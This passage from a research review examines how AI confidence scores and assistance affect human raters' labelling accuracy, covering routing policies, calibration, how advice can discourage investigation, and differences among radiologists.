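| 0.70 | 70% | 70.5% | 73% | Assisted rater |
| 0.05 | 95% | 74.3% | 83% | AI's label |

For the statement at 0.70, the assisted rater's accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 45% = 73%. The AI confidently labels the statement at 0.05 false, and that label is right 95% of the time. Assistance improves the rater's accuracy most on this statement, by almost 9 points, but the project would do even better to use the AI's label without asking a rater.

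### Measuring accuracy at each level of confidence

The gain and loss may not stay fixed, because real raters may respond differently to confident and unconfident advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) measures the assisted column directly as V(x), the accuracy of people who see a calibrated AI probability of x that a statement is true. The AI's own accuracy at that point is the larger of x and 1 − x. If V(x) is lower than that, the project should use the AI's label.

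For the remaining items, the project still has to decide whether to show people the AI's probability. Hiding it is like pooling the items and telling people only the average probability. In the researchers' data, people's accuracy (V) is 73% when the AI's probability is 0.24 and 79% when it is 0.81, so people who saw those probabilities on equal numbers of statements would average 76%. If they knew only that about half of the statements were true, V predicts an accuracy of about 63%. When V curves upwards like this, showing the probability is never worse than hiding it. Where V is nearly a straight line, hiding the probability barely lowers accuracy.

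Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia passages. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calibrated its raw scores by sorting them into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each rated 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers.

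These participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but their accuracy differed widely at particular levels of confidence. The participants were more accurate than the AI only when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69. The table divides the statements into three bands and adds unaided accuracy from a later group.

| AI's probability (band average) | AI alone | Unaided people | People shown the probability, V(x) |
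|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 (0.24) | 76% | 61% | 73% |
| 0.40 to 0.68 (0.57) | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Above 0.68 (0.81) | 81% | 74% | 79% |

Assistance raised accuracy by 12 points in the lowest band and 5 points in the highest, but the AI alone was more accurate than assisted raters in both. Assistance did not raise accuracy in the middle band, where human raters were worth using.

People were less accurate than the AI in the outer bands because they gave its probability too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found themselves. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In their model of how people combine evidence, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

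### Testing the predictions

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each rated eight statements under each of five policies. The researchers had predicted each policy's accuracy from the first group's V(x).

| Confident statements | What people saw on the statements they rated | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides | Only the average probability for those statements | 74.8% | 74.7% |
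| People decide | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide | One of three band averages | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The third prediction was the easiest to make, since it repeats the policy that the first group had used. When people decided everything, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Once the AI handled the statements it was confident about, seeing the probability added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. People were still useful, because the best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points.

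A project could therefore leave out the assistance and lose almost nothing. This keeps people's judgements independent of the AI, as does the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues tested. It also saves labour. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement with the AI's help. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about, the average over all statements fell to about 20 seconds if people had help with the rest and 16 if they didn't.

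The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, whichever policy produced it. This assumption can fail because a batch of statements all at 0.5 has the same average as an equal mix of statements at 0 and 1, but people may find the mix much easier. Something like this probably explains why unaided people did 1.6 points better than predicted, since they also found statements slightly easier when the AI was confident about them. The error was small here, but a project whose raters and AI find the same items easy should test the chosen policy before relying on it.

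Participants also learned the correct answer after every statement, which few labelling projects can offer. Jones and colleagues found that feedback changes how people respond to an assistant's record, so V(x) may differ without feedback.

Researchers can also use V(x) to forecast accuracy with a new model without collecting new ratings. Agarwal and colleagues combined the first group's V(x) with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026 that could search the web. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people and reach 86.7% accuracy. If people judged every statement while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

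The forecast assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The reference labels are also unreliable. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the reference label, and 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. The predicted benefit of involving people, a third of a point, is too small to be meaningful with such labels.

### Two routing studies with different results

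For their fact-checking task, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence if more than 62% of its valid samples agreed. They decided the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences by a majority vote of people.

| Who labelled the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unaided people | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

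The overall improvement is the share of items that people label multiplied by their advantage over the AI on those items. For unaided people, that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. A range of cutoffs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky cutoff.

The further 2-point gain from assistance is less certain. The unaided votes came from the first wave of the study, while the assisted votes came later, from a pool that included people who had already practised the task. In the third wave, when both groups worked at the same time, routing reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence. It reached only 88.9% with people who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence. In the fairest comparison, then, routing helped and assistance added about 0.2 points more, which agrees with the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

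Shi and colleagues had much less success with routing across their eight datasets of safety-related judgements. They tried several measures of confidence, including the model's stated confidence and how often five sampled answers agreed. Some routing policies sent an item to people when the model's confidence was low, and others compared the model's confidence with the raters'. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of rescaling it, and a pairing of people with a model. On average, even the best policy in each configuration scored 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. They picked the best policy by its score on the test items, which should have made routing look better than it was.

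Some configurations improved accuracy, but the gains were generally far smaller than those a perfect selector would have produced. The routers mostly failed to identify which items to send to people.

### Whether confidence finds the errors

Suppose an AI labels 1,000 items and gets 200 wrong. A project sends the 300 items with the lowest confidence to people, who are right on 70% of them.

| | AI errors among the 300 | AI's accuracy on the 300 | Errors after people label them | Change in overall accuracy |
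|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence finds many errors | 120 | 60% | 90 | +3 points |
| Confidence is unrelated to errors | 60 | 80% | 90 | −3 points |

The AI and the people are equally accurate overall in both rows. Routing works in the first row because the AI does worse than people on the items where its confidence is low.

In Jain and colleagues' study, the low-confidence sentences contained a large share of the AI's mistakes. People's accuracy also fell on those sentences, but much less than the AI's. Shi and colleagues' confidence measures predicted correctness less well. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen one of its correct answers than for a randomly chosen one of its wrong answers about 73% of the time. For Gemini the figure was 68%, and guessing would give 50%. Agreement among the human raters was an even poorer guide to whether they were right, at 64%.

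A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help choose which items should get assistance. For example, a model that is right on 65% of items and reports 65% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the confidence scores improved their overall calibration without necessarily making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

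The two studies also differ in other ways. Jain and colleagues had one task and an AI trained for it, and chose their cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the result. Shi and colleagues fitted each routing policy to items pooled from six datasets, then applied it to all eight. The same stated confidence can correspond to quite different accuracy on questions about culture and questions about deception. Even after rescaling, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 14 to 18 points within individual datasets. We can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the difference in results.

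Shi and colleagues also trained probes on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to predict from its internal activity whether an answer was correct. Neither the probes nor the other internal measures they tried consistently beat the better single source. Another router used a language model to read each item and decide who should answer. It found more of the items that people could correct than a router based on agreement between samples did, but it also overrode more of the AI's correct answers. Both routers missed many of the same mistakes on deception tasks.

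Before building a router, a team can sort a sample of labelled items by the AI's confidence and compare the AI's accuracy with that of unaided people in each band. If the AI is at least as accurate as people in every band, routing items by confidence won't produce more accurate labels than using the AI alone.

Routing also changes which forms of assistance are worth using. Shi and colleagues compared routers that used assisted raters with routers that used unaided ones. Most of the gain from assistance disappeared, because the router already chose the model's answer on 60% to 70% of items. The losses on items the model got wrong partly remained, at 7.2 points with the list of answers and 1.7 points (not significant) with subtasks. Raters who had subtasks were also more confident, so the router chose their answers more often. A project that routes items should therefore choose assistance that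 causes little loss on items the model gets wrong, even if its gain is modest.

Finally, routing does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' best result, about 170 sentences still had the wrong label, and roughly 125 of these were confident AI verdicts that no person reviewed. A developer who uses raters to find an AI's mistakes should also send them a random sample of confident items.

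### When advice stops people from looking further

Even correct advice can make decisions worse if it leads people to stop gathering information. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show this in *Does AI Help or Harm?* with a mathematical model of a perfectly rational decision maker who must spend resources to investigate.

In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient, who may be in one of three conditions. Not treating is worth zero in all three conditions.

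| Condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. The decisions are worth 0.364 on average, and the investigation costs 0.244, which leaves 0.120.

Now the doctor has an AI that detects with perfect accuracy whether the condition is severe. If it is, the doctor treats the patient, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. If it isn't, the patient has a one-in-three chance of being low-risk and a two-in-three chance of being harmed by treatment. Investigating could still identify the low-risk patients, but treating them has too little benefit to justify the effort, so the doctor stops investigating and treats no one whose condition isn't severe.

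The value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is better off because investigating is no longer a burden, but low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them. Similarly, in code review, an assistant might correctly report that a program has no security hole, and a busy rater might then stop looking and miss a smaller bug. This mistake would lower accuracy on items where the assistant was right, so researchers would miss it if they looked for harm only where the assistant was wrong.

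However, Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never lower the expected quality of a rational person's decisions when there are only two possible states, such as true and false. The proof assumes that people know how reliable the advice is, and it covers a broad class of models in which gathering information takes more effort the more it is expected to reduce uncertainty. The losses that researchers have measured on two-label tasks therefore need another explanation, such as misplaced trust. With more than two labels, advice still does no harm in their model if every correct label is equally valuable. If some are worth more than others, advice can do harm when there are at least four labels, for example by drawing attention towards a less important one.

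If harmful advice exists in this model, making advice steadily more informative can first make decisions worse, because it discourages investigation, and then make them better, once the advice is good enough to replace that investigation.

It is uncertain how much this matters in labelling. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. But the researchers estimate that seeing the AI's probability made participants' own information only slightly less accurate, mostly on statements the AI rated as probably false. Recording which sources raters open, as well as their final labels, would show whether AI assistance is replacing their own research.

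### Which raters gain most

The earlier arithmetic suggests that skilled raters should benefit less from the same assistant. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for this pattern in existing data from 227 radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the predictions and 90.61% with them. The reference labels came from the average judgement of five expert radiologists.

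Comparing radiologists' unaided skill with their improvement from AI can easily make it look as if less skilled radiologists benefit more, even when they don't. If a radiologist happens to do badly on one unaided case, that case lowers their measured skill and raises their measured improvement. To avoid this, Martin measured each radiologist's skill on all the unaided cases except the one used to calculate the improvement.

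Radiologists who were more accurate without help gained less from assistance. Their improvement was 0.34 points smaller for each standard deviation of unaided accuracy, which just missed significance (p = 0.052). The difference grew to 0.69 points (p = 0.005) after controlling for calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their average accuracy. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more, by 0.49 points per standard deviation when unaided accuracy was held equal (p = 0.026). A plausible reason is that people who know how often they are wrong are better at deciding when to take advice.

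These are associations, and they are not very stable. Neither was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. In 2024, Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists from the same experiment and found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who would benefit. Most of the radiologists in Martin's analysis also saw different cases with and without AI. The analysis does not separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so we can't tell whether skilled radiologists gained less from correct AI advice or were harmed more by incorrect advice.

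The figures don't justify taking the assistant away from good raters. Judging by accuracy alone, we would still expect a radiologist one standard deviation above average to improve by about 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 for one a standard deviation below. If the help is slow, though, that small gain might not justify the extra time.

Tailoring the policy to the type of rater may also help less than tailoring it to the item. Agarwal and colleagues grouped participants by comprehension of the instructions, early performance, effort and overconfidence, then calculated the best policy for each group. This raised predicted accuracy by at most half a point in any group compared with using one policy for everyone. They did not test the separate policies, and their participants were amateurs working for less than an hour. Raters who do the job for months may come to differ much more. A project team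 can check this by randomly switching assistance on and off for each rater, then calculating the gain and loss separately for more and less skilled raters.
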